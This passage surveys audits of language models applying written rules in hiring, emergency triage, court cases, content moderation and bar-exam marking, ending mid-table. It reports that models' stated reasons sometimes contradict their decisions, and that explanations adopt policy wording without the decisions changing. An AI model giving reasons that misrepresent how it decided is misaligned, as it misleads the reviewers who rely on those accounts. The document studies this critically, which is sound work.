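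Roy and colleagues built on this method to test how the form of the answer affects the decision. They took 14 Indian job descriptions, from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, and made 15 versions of a résumé for each, 210 in all. The base version had only the required qualifications. Seven versions left out one, two or three of these, and seven added preferred qualifications. Fifteen people with experience in these fields checked a sample of the edits, and about 80% of their judgments agreed with the intended order.

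Four downloadable models assessed the résumés in six formats: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a finding on each qualification, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. The table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, in which a model judged the résumé less favourably after the researchers removed required qualifications. For shortlisting, "less favourably" means the model shortlisted the résumé less often over 20 runs.

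| Model | Shortlisting, one removed | Score, one removed | Shortlisting, three removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 11 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 14 | 11 | 14 |

Removing a required qualification changed scores much more reliably than it changed shortlisting decisions. Adding preferred qualifications also changed few shortlisting decisions, but this is reasonable because an applicant who meets every requirement should pass anyway. It is more worrying when the decision stayed the same after a required qualification was removed. This might reflect a lenient reading of "required" or a failure to detect the gap, as with the backend engineer whom MiniMax-M3 kept shortlisting.

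The format with a finding on each qualification helps separate these explanations. MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the removed required qualifications, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%. MiniMax-M3 therefore seems to have missed many of the gaps, at least when asked about them directly, though its scores still fell in 13 of the 14 jobs. Telling it that every requirement is mandatory would not help with gaps it does not detect.

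#### Unequal weights for equal requirements

Roy and colleagues also fitted a regression to the scores, with a separate coefficient for each qualification in each job and extra terms for removing several at once. The backend engineering job listed three tested qualifications as required, with no indication that one mattered more than another. Removing the evidence for each changed the score out of 100 by these amounts:

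| Model | Databases and SQL | REST APIs (links between programs) | Automated testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | −7.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.9 | −5.5 | +2.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | −3.9 | −3.8 | +0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −19.6 | −10.7 | −3.7 |

GPT-OSS-120B took off about five times as many points for missing database skills as for missing testing skills. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took off the most points for missing REST API skills. The effects of the three required qualifications differed significantly in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model. Some of these differences could come from the résumés, if one qualification took up more of the text than another. But the four models ranked the qualifications differently when given the same résumés, so the text cannot explain all of them.

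#### Cutoffs and presentation order

Since scores respond better to qualifications, an employer might shortlist everyone above a cutoff score, but the appropriate cutoff depends on the model. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own shortlisting decisions and found 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A résumé with a score of 60 would therefore pass the cutoffs for the first two models and fail those for the other two. Even the best cutoff reproduced DeepSeek's decisions with only 78% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on shortlisted and on rejected résumés. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) had three models judge the same résumés and found that their final judgments differed on 39%.

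Comparing applicants directly avoids the need for a cutoff, but makes the order of presentation matter. All four models in the audit chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and the difference was largest for Nemotron-3-Ultra, at 58%. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Some of the remaining cases may have been ties, which the models were allowed to declare. When the models ranked four résumés, the strongest one did best when it was presented last.

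Other models show the opposite order effect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that being listed first among four candidates improved a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 positions across five models. Because the direction of the effect varies between models, an employer can't correct for it with a general rule, such as listing the strongest-looking applicants last, and would have to present each comparison in several orders.

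#### Decisions that contradict their reasons

In a separate part of the audit, Roy and colleagues found that a model's decision sometimes contradicted its stated reasons. For example, a model could mark a qualification as not met while citing evidence that the applicant had it. Almost all of these contradictions appeared when an outside instruction had reversed the decision, so they are weak evidence of how often contradictions occur in ordinary screening. They do show that a reviewer who reads only the decision, or only the reasons, can miss a problem that comparing the two would make obvious.

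### Names, then and now

A name is not a qualification, so the criteria exclude any weight a model gives it. Most early research on hiring models tested the effect of names, following a well-known experiment on human employers. In that experiment, described in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They reported in 2004 that applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

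Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. Gender audits have often found a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, JobFair, found seven of ten models significantly biased against men in at least one industry.

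The newest audits find smaller effects. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons of names across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In the hiring rankings, they could rule out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 positions, but their lending and triage tests were less sensitive. Roy and colleagues found no significant effect of Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes. When they tested American and South Asian first names, only Nemotron-3-Ultra showed significant differences between groups. Its median score for one surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

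Models respond more to race and gender when these are explicit than when only a name signals them. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, stated each applicant's race, gender, age, citizenship and education in the prompt and had 18 models rate all 32 combinations. In hiring, Black applicants scored 1.14 points out of 100 more than White applicants on average, and women 0.37 more than men. Castleman and colleagues found that when only names signalled race and gender, models wrongly chose applicants from each group over an equally qualified one 10% to 12% of the time. When awards and memberships made the group explicit, the rate was 14% for White men and 22% to 25% for the other groups. Real applications seldom state race as bluntly as Chupilkin's prompts, but they do mention awards and memberships.

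### Whether an unstated weight is a fault

Combining several criteria into one score requires weighting them. If the job posting gives no weights, a model that supplies them hasn't disobeyed anyone, and a human recruiter would have had to do the same. This objection seems right about the backend engineering job. Nobody told GPT-OSS-120B that databases and testing mattered equally, and an engineer might well agree that databases matter more. An employer who asks for a score authorises some weighing, even without realising it.

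The objection does not apply when a model picks the weaker applicant in a pair covered by the first axiom, because no permitted weighting supports that choice. It also does not apply to weights on race or gender, which an employer generally has no legal power to authorise.

Extra criteria are a harder case. Chupilkin's hiring prompt described an operations manager with eight years of relevant experience who "meets every essential skill listed in the job description", and did not ask for a degree. A degree still added 2.13 points to the rating on average, and the effect was positive in all 18 models. Some employers drop degree requirements on purpose, to reach people who learned on the job. A model that rewards degrees anyway partly reverses that policy, even if a degree is evidence of general ability, which every employer wants. The effect is small, but the average rating was already 94.68,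 which left little room for a larger one. It would matter mostly for applicants close to a cutoff or to each other in a ranking.

Even a weight that an employer would accept is a problem if the employer doesn't know about it. A firm that replaced DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-OSS-120B would increase the penalty for missing database skills from about 4 points to about 20 without changing its job posting. Applicants would face a different hiring policy that nobody at the firm had chosen. To catch this beforehand, an employer could use the factorial method to run invented applicants through the model, then show the hiring manager the coefficients and ask whether a year's experience or a missing skill should count for that much.

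## Triage and court experiments that change facts the rules do not mention

Emergency departments and courts have written rules that narrow which facts should affect a decision. Researchers can test whether other facts affect a model's decision with a counterfactual design, which extends the idea of swapping names on résumés to any kind of fact. They give the model a case and record its decision, then change one fact that the rule doesn't mention and ask again. The facts the rule does mention stay the same, so a model that relied only on the rule should give the same decision both times.

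In the triage experiments, the decision is a level of urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. If a model gives the original case level y₀ and the changed case level y₁, the shift is y₁ − y₀. A positive shift means the model rated the changed case less urgent, and a negative shift means more urgent. If an added sentence moves 10 patients in 100 to the next less urgent level and another 10 to the next more urgent level, a fifth of the decisions have changed but the average shift is zero, and the model may be sensitive to any change in the text. If the sentence moves all 20 in the same direction, the added fact itself seems to influence the decision.

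### The Emergency Severity Index

Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), in which a triage nurse works through four questions. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave models this version:

1. Does the patient need an immediate life-saving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, the level is 1.
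2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient confused, lethargic or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
3. How many kinds of resource will the patient need? None means level 5, and one means level 4.
4. If the patient needs two or more, are any vital signs in the danger zone? For adults, this means a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92%. If so, the level is 2, and otherwise it is 3.

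An X-ray counts as one resource, an injected drug counts as another, and a repeat prescription counts as none. A patient with a swollen ankle is therefore level 4 if they need only an X-ray, but level 3 if the staff will also inject a painkiller.

The fourth question needs little judgment once someone has measured the vital signs. The second depends on the vague term "high-risk", and the third asks the nurse to predict what colleagues will do, which may vary between hospitals. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) point out in *ELICITED* that the urgency of a complaint can also depend on when it began, the patient's medical history and their medication, which the nurse often has to ask about. A nurse who assigns a level before getting those answers is often deciding a case the criteria leave open.

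### Background facts in two wordings

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, January 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on records of 220 emergency visits. Each record gave the patient's age, gender, race, vital signs, pain score and main reason for the visit. Zhang added a sentence about one of 32 background facts, such as insurance or housing, in either a favourable or an unfavourable version. For example, the patient either had comprehensive private insurance or was uninsured and had delayed care because of the cost. Zhang prompted the model to use only standard Emergency Severity Index (ESI) principles.

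For about three-quarters of these facts, the average level differed significantly between the two versions. For some facts, both versions moved the level in the same direction, which Zhang takes as a sign that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. But the original files did not mention these subjects, so both versions also made the file longer and raised a new topic. For example, a note that a patient feels safe at home may suggest that someone had a reason to ask.

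Zhang removed some clinical details from the sentences but not all. One favourable version states that the patient arrived within ten minutes of the first symptoms, while its counterpart describes long travel delays. A nurse assessing a suspected stroke might reasonably consider that difference. The three-quarters figure therefore probably overstates how often the model gave weight to irrelevant details.

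The model also treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of urgency. In the hospital records, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same level of urgency. A model could therefore rate White patients as more urgent on average even if it gave no weight to race itself.

### A prompt that listed what to ignore

Zhang's prompt did not specify which background facts to ignore. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (October 2026), Aljohani, Ho and colleagues gave models a list of facts that must not affect the triage level, including race, language, insurance, housing and safety at home. They tested ten downloadable models on 352 visits to a children's emergency department and 245 cases in the style of the ESI handbook. They excluded one model because it gave the same answer in all five runs for fewer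 than 4% of cases. The other nine almost always repeated their answers, so random variation between runs explains little of the results below.

The table shows how often each model changed its level when the researchers added the patient's race or language:

| Model | Real visits | Handbook-style cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for triage | 5% | 4% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 11% | 3% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | 13% | 10% |
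| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 23% | 11% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% | 27% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 72% | 75% |

Neither size nor medical training reliably made models ignore these facts. The best model had further training on triage cases that nurses had labelled. Its training also included 245 handbook-style cases, which may have inflated its score on cases of that type. All but one of the models changed fewer triage levels on the handbook-style cases than on real visits. Perhaps the handbook-style cases fit one level more clearly, so an added fact was less likely to change the model's choice.

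Many of these changes may not reflect a weight on race or language. Across all kinds of added facts, GPT-OSS-120B rated 20.4% of cases more urgent and 20.3% less urgent, so its average shift was almost zero. In their tests of missing facts, Watanabe and colleagues also added an irrelevant sentence to check whether any extra text would change decisions. Aljohani and colleagues had no such control, and even a note that the patient spoke English changed 19% of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions.

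Comparing opposite versions of the same fact is more informative, because both versions add a line of text. The table gives the percentage of real visits that each version of Qwen2.5-7B made less or more urgent:

| Added fact | Original: less urgent | Original: more urgent | Fine-tuned: less urgent | Fine-tuned: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Needs an interpreter | 9 | 17 | 4 | 2 |
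| Stable housing | 18 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 3 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe at home | 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Concerns about safety at home | 2 | 33 | 1 | 4 |
| Came by private vehicle | 15 | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| Ambulance crew called ahead | 5 | 28 | 6 | 4 |

The original model generally treated hardship as a sign of urgency and stability as a sign that the child could wait. Race mattered less. The model lowered the urgency of 9% of children labelled White and raised it for 7%, compared with 11% and 9% of children labelled Black. Moving homeless children up makes children with stable homes wait longer with the same symptoms.

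The prompt had banned housing and safety at home as reasons, so these shifts are errors rather than hidden discretion. It did not specifically ban considering how the patient arrived, so a model that treated a call from an ambulance crew as a sign of urgency was closer to using discretion, although the prompt also limited models to clinical facts.

A model could also pass this kind of test by ignoring every added line, so the researchers added facts that should change the urgency level. When they added that the child was having a seizure on arrival, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case and the original model in 86%.

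Some of the fine-tuned model's remaining shifts are hard to interpret. It lowered the urgency rating of 10.5% of cases when told of an overnight or weekend surge in patients, compared with 6.5% when told it was a weekday. The researchers find this worrying, because a child's condition is no less urgent when the department is busy. But the model also lowered more ratings when told the department was quiet (9.9%) than when told it was overcrowded (6.0%), so crowding did not shift its ratings in a consistent direction.

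### Relevant facts that change too little

A model can also depart from a rule by giving too little weight to facts that the rule does mention. In September 2026, Srirag and colleagues tested this by revealing nurse-patient conversations in stages to six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 425 simulated conversations based on hospital records and 50 written by clinicians. The first four turns covered the chief complaint, and later turns added symptoms, medical history and vital signs.

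Removing the first four turns changed how well the models' triage levels matched the correct ones. Removing turns from the first half of the remaining conversation made almost no difference, although the ESI's questions about resources and vital signs depend partly on what comes up after the complaint. When asked, the models could extract relevant details, including warning signs, from the later turns, but they seem to have had trouble using those details to choose a level.

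For the four downloadable models, the researchers also measured surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct level. Higher surprisal means a lower probability. As each conversation added evidence, surprisal rose by an average of between 0.74 and 1.82, depending on the model. This corresponds to the probability of the correct level falling to about half its starting value for the best model and a sixth for the worst.

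Three clinicians and the models then judged 50 of the simulated conversations. They could wait for more information before committing to a level, and the clinicians tended to do so, but most of the models committed early. The researchers scored both with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement and penalises large mistakes more than small ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce. The clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.30.

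Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first information received. But when they moved the chief complaint to the end of the conversation, the models' agreement with the correct triage levels returned to normal once the models saw the complaint. The complaint's content therefore seems to have mattered more than its position. In effect, the models added the premise that the complaint mostly determines the level.

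### Comparison with nurses

Triage nurses also make many mistakes. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million US emergency visits in which nurses assigned the wrong level, by the study's definition, 32.2% of the time. They rated patients as less urgent than they should have in 3.3% of visits and as more urgent in 28.9%.

These figures are not directly comparable with the models' shift rates. A model that gave every patient level 3 would have a shift rate of zero and still assign many patients the wrong level. None of the three triage experiments gave nurses the same file with and without an added fact, so they provide no human shift rate. Aljohani and colleagues cite studies showing that the levels nurses assign vary by patients' sex, race, language and insurance. But symptoms cannot be held fixed in hospital records as they can in an experiment, so some of that variation may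 reflect real differences in illness.

### When a changed decision is justified

An ambulance crew that calls ahead has already seen the patient. A recent hospital stay for a related complaint may make complications more likely, and a child who is unsafe at home may have unreported injuries. Aljohani and colleagues accept that such facts can be clinically meaningful, and use "potential bias" only for shifts without a clinical justification. Yet their prompt told models to ignore recent hospital stays and safety at home, so a model that disobeyed it could sometimes have made a better triage decision.

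A factor that predicts risk should not necessarily count in the decision. Homelessness may well predict a worse recovery, but a hospital could still decide that patients with the same symptoms should wait equally long. Whoever is responsible for the rule should make that choice. If a model gives weight to homelessness and its output doesn't show this, the model has made the choice for them, even if its prediction is accurate.

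### Judges and GPT-4o on the same appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. The experiment independently varied the direction of a precedent and whether the defendant was described sympathetically. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the description. The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. This is a human counterpart to latent discretion, because the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

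*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of the 31 judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) found the same pattern when 91 law students decided the case.

The irrelevant fact certainly influenced GPT-4o less than it influenced the judges. It is less clear that GPT-4o followed a rule more strictly, because Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, and a weak precedent does not necessarily settle a case. Hart and Dworkin would disagree about what a judge should do with one. GPT-4o's decisions may rest on an added premise that even a weak precedent should decide the appeal.

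Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges, for example by telling it to consider sympathy or asking it to predict how a panel would rule. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but still dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Their summary in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they edited, calls this tendency "deeply embedded in its architecture". A few unsuccessful prompts cannot establish that, and later experiments suggest the instructions matter a great deal.

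### Later experiments with judges and other people

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments used short invented cases and produced about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less strict, but they remained much more rigid than people.

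The models thus seem to have strictly applied whichever standard the prompt named, whether or not it was the law. An operator who wants both law and justice to count would probably have to specify how to combine them. That would be difficult, since most people who balance the two could not state the weights they use.

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeated a study in which human judges decided a case about a car accident. The original study, Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide the case. It varied the law, the law's form (a firm rule or a looser standard), and legally irrelevant sympathies. It found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

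The accident case required deciding which jurisdiction's law applied. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on an April 2026 lecture by Posner, AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal errors. Under a loose standard, though, some of the judges' departures from the expected answer may have been within their discretion.

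Sympathy had a large effect on judges' decisions in the study of the appeal, but no detectable effect in the study of the accident case. The evidence that sympathy sways judges but not models is therefore weaker than the evidence that models apply legal rules more consistently than judges do.

### Why models seem stricter in court than in triage

Nobody has tested the same models in both kinds of experiment, so any explanation of the difference is tentative. Posner suggests that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which present decisions as following from legal reasons. The judges in the war crimes experiment left the defendant's character out of their reasons, and if real opinions do the same, a model trained on them would rarely see sympathy given as a reason for a decision. Medical records and textbooks, by contrast, often mention ambulances, housing and earlier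 visits along with a patient's symptoms. A model that learned how each profession writes could therefore ignore sympathy in an appeal and still respond to the mention of an ambulance in triage.

The form of the decision probably matters too. An appeal court upholds a decision or overturns it, so an irrelevant fact changes the result only if it pushes the model across that one boundary. The ESI's five levels have four boundaries, and placing a patient near one of them can depend on a guess about resources. Spamann and Klöhn also built their case around one easily understood legal issue, whereas Zhang's files contained little more than a complaint and some measurements. A small influence is more likely to change the result when the rule and the known facts leave more room for judgment, which would also explain why most models in the October audit changed fewer levels on the handbook-style cases.

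Model choice could explain some of the difference. Most models in the October audit were small, while Posner and Saran used GPT-4o and Katz and Zamir used commercial models. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B changed more than half its triage levels when the researchers added race or language, while the much smaller MedLLaMA2-7B changed only 11%.

### Whether strictness is desirable

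Posner considers the models' strictness a possible weakness. Experienced judges presumably decide better than law students, so a model that resembles the students may lack something the judges have learned. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in his lecture. In the summary of their first experiment, he and Saran also doubt that strictly applying the rules is desirable in many cases.

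*Riggs v. Palmer*, Dworkin's inheritance case, partly supports them, because strictly applying the statutes would have rewarded a murderer. But the court stated the principle it relied on, so others could examine and criticise it. The judges in the war crimes experiment responded to the defendant's character but gave other reasons. That is a poor example of judicial wisdom, since a defendant cannot challenge a consideration the judge never mentions. Strictness seems clearly desirable when it keeps out a fact the rule's authors meant to exclude, such as a patient's insurance, but it is a fault when it prevents an exception they would have wanted, as when a triage model disregards an ambulance crew's warning.

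Consistency is another possible advantage. Katz and Zamir found much less variation in the models' decisions than in people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a 2026 sentencing study, found that every model it tested deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The study treats that average as a conservative benchmark for accuracy, since nobody knows the correct sentence. But a model that always gave roughly the average sentence would do well on this measure even if the average were too harsh. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can LLMs Rank?* that their consistency tests for triage and housing similarly cannot detect a perfectly consistent bias.

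Strict adherence to law also doesn't settle a decision when the law permits more than one choice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment on whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable deal comes along and they can fully compensate the other party. The researchers collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it 3.9% of the time. The damages owed were the same in either case, so the difference came from the models' own positions on whether compensation justifies breaking a promise.

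## Comparisons of readers who apply the same text: moderation and exam marking

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave nearly opposite advice about breaking a contract, on a point that the law left to the person asking. Disagreements like this can reveal cases that the text leaves open, even when nobody can list the permitted readings of a term in advance. If two careful readers apply the same text to the same case and decide differently, the text may allow both decisions. But one reader may also have made a mistake, or might decide differently on a second attempt.

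### Separating different readings from noise and error

The simplest check is to run each model several times on the same case. If one model passes an applicant ten times out of ten and another fails the same applicant every time, noise can't explain the difference. Researchers can also ask each reader which words support its decision. If one reader cites a definition and the other cites its exception, they probably interpret the text differently, but a reader who cites a clause that doesn't exist has made an error. People who know the text can also review the disputed cases. If they reject one of the decisions, it was probably an error. If they accept both or can't agree, the text probably leaves the case open.

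Each check can fail. A model can repeat the same error on every run, and a clause cited after the decision may not have influenced it. Reviewers can be wrong or share an assumption that the text doesn't support.

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which two readers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two moderators each mark 90% of posts as safe. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of posts. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.09/0.18 = 0.5.

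### Models applying Bluesky's moderation policy

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) compared models that applied the policy of the social network Bluesky. The researchers collected 4,000 posts in four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two researchers judged every post, with a kappa of 0.81 for their agreement, and a third settled most of their disagreements.

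The policy text had 177 rules. Eleven were short definitions of labels such as "rude" and "threat", 88 came from Bluesky's community guidelines, and 78 gave the scope of each label and its exceptions. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers assembled most of these 78 rules from the documentation of an image classifier that Bluesky relies on, with Claude drafting the wording. The models were applying a reconstruction of the policy, which may differ from what Bluesky's moderators apply.

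In the instruction-driven condition, the models received some or all of this text. With only the one-line label definitions, they flagged far more random posts than the human reviewers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and improved F1 scores by up to 25%. The definitions alone seem to have left many cases undecided, and the models mostly flagged those posts.

In the example-driven condition, the models received the label definitions with ten of Bluesky's past decisions for each label and ten safe posts. The table gives F1 scores on the random posts, where 1 is perfect:

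| Model | Full policy text | Typical past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own service scored 0.22, because it caught only 12% of the unsafe posts. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe, so all these figures are rough.

The models did best when the examples were the most typical posts for each label, and much worse when they were past posts resembling the one under review. This is surprising, since a lawyer would normally look for the closest precedent. But like Hart's boy in church, a model has to infer which features of an example matter. If it is given dozens of similar posts, most of which Bluesky had labelled, it may apply the label on resemblance alone.

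### What the models cited when they disagreed

The models usually chose the same label. They agreed least on the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, so the researchers asked them to explain their decisions on these posts and quote the passages that supported each decision. Gemma 4 cited 88 of the 177 rules and Qwen3.5 cited 93, while about 40% were cited by neither. Majumdar and colleagues call the cited rules a small subset, which seems too strong when each model cited about half. Some rules, such as those on evading bans, could hardly apply to an individual post. Within the community guidelines, however, the models relied on a handful of rules.

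To compare citations, the researchers ranked the rules by how often each model cited them and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, the correlation was 0.87 on posts where they chose the same label and 0.48 where they chose different ones. For Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the corresponding figures were 0.82 and 0.58.

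Some of this fall was bound to happen, because models that choose different labels for a post, such as "porn" and "sexual", will quote different definitions. Disputes in which one model labelled a post "rude" and the other called it safe are more informative. In these, Gemma 4 tended to quote the definition of "rude", while Qwen3.5 tended to quote the exceptions, one of which allows crude language that doesn't attack a particular person or group. Both had found the relevant part of the policy but disagreed about whether the exception applied.

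Two of the researchers, who were not professional moderators, then reviewed the posts on which Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 disagreed. For each post, they judged separately which decision was better and which had better support from the policy. They could also answer "both" or "neither". Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.27 for the decisions and 0.25 for the support. For example, Gemma 4 had labelled one crude post about Christ "intolerant", and Qwen3.5 had labelled it "rude". One reviewer accepted both labels, and the other preferred Gemma 4's.

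The reviews suggest that the disputes were of different kinds. Where Gemma 4 chose "sexual" and Qwen3.5 chose "porn", the reviewers preferred Gemma 4's label 89% of the time, so many of Qwen3.5's labels were probably errors. On the disputes between "rude" and safe, the reviewers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time, as we would expect if the criteria didn't settle many of those cases.

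### Reclaimed slurs and the stated policies

Members of a group sometimes use a slur against that group with pride or affection, which linguists call reclaiming it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), a November 2026 audit, tested how models treat this use in 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay men or women. At least five members of the relevant community had annotated each post. The audit compared the annotators' majority view with the output of four general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four moderation systems. Most of these systems are now old.

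The audit also compared decisions with the systems' stated policies. LlamaGuard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of personal characteristics. Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed use does neither, so it should not be flagged under this definition. Yet LlamaGuard 3 flagged many reclaimed posts, overwhelmingly as hate, and assigned them largely the same hazard categories as derogatory posts.

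It is harder to show that the other systems departed from their policies. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but its developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, and its hate speech category has no definition. ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs and permits positive references to a protected group. A reclaimed slur can be both, and the policy as Chance and Chang describe it has no rule for resolving that conflict.

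The systems agreed poorly with the community annotators, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30. A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce, and nearly every system scored below zero for the slur against Black people.

Noise explains little of this, because the general models gave almost the same explanations on three repeat runs. But a missing fact might explain some of it. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group in question, and the basic prompt did not include this assumption. A post rarely shows who wrote it, so a model that assumed the author was an outsider could reasonably call the same words derogatory. The model and the annotators would then disagree about whether the author belonged to the group, but could still share the same definition of a reclaimed slur.

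A second prompt supplied that assumption along with definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory". With it, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation system agreed more with the annotators, while Llama 3 and WildChat agreed less, because most of the labels they changed had been right. Since the prompt added both the assumption and the definitions at once, the audit can't show which caused the changes.

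For ShieldGemma, the researchers added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the system became more lenient towards real abuse. Chance and Chang could not steer LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard through the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues replaced the built-in policy of a later version, Llama Guard 4, but it still did worse than the general model it came from.

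The second prompt changed the explanations more than the decisions. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", became common in the models' reasons, and the models also used some of the prompt's vocabulary for reclaimed use when explaining why a post was derogatory. A moderator checking those explanations would see the policy's language and might conclude that the model had applied the policy, even where the decision was the same as before. Cited clauses are also weak evidence that a model applied them, unless the citations differ in ways that fit the decisions.

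### One bar exam answer with marks of 1, 7 and 8

Exam marking allows a cleaner comparison because every marker can work from the same documents. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 models mark 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Each marker received the question, the official answer, the candidate's answer and the Bar Council's grading regulation.

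The regulation awards marks out of 10 according to whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is:

| Reasoning | Correct final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | No band |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | No band |

It does not define "unusable" or "good", or specify what to do when a correct answer omits the most important section of the law.

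One question concerned a company that had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the government had not yet published the change in the Royal Gazette. Two of the former directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The official answer was that the seller could demand payment from the company. A company can normally rely on a registered change of directors, but Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code stops it from doing so against someone who dealt with it in good faith. In the second part of the question, the new directors made a purchase, which the company also had to honour.

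The candidate reached the right conclusion on both parts. On the first, they argued that outsiders could not be expected to know of an unpublished change, and that buying refrigerators was within the company's stated purpose under Section 66. This argument comes close to the good-faith exception, but they never mentioned Section 1023/1.

| Marker | Mark | View of the reasoning |
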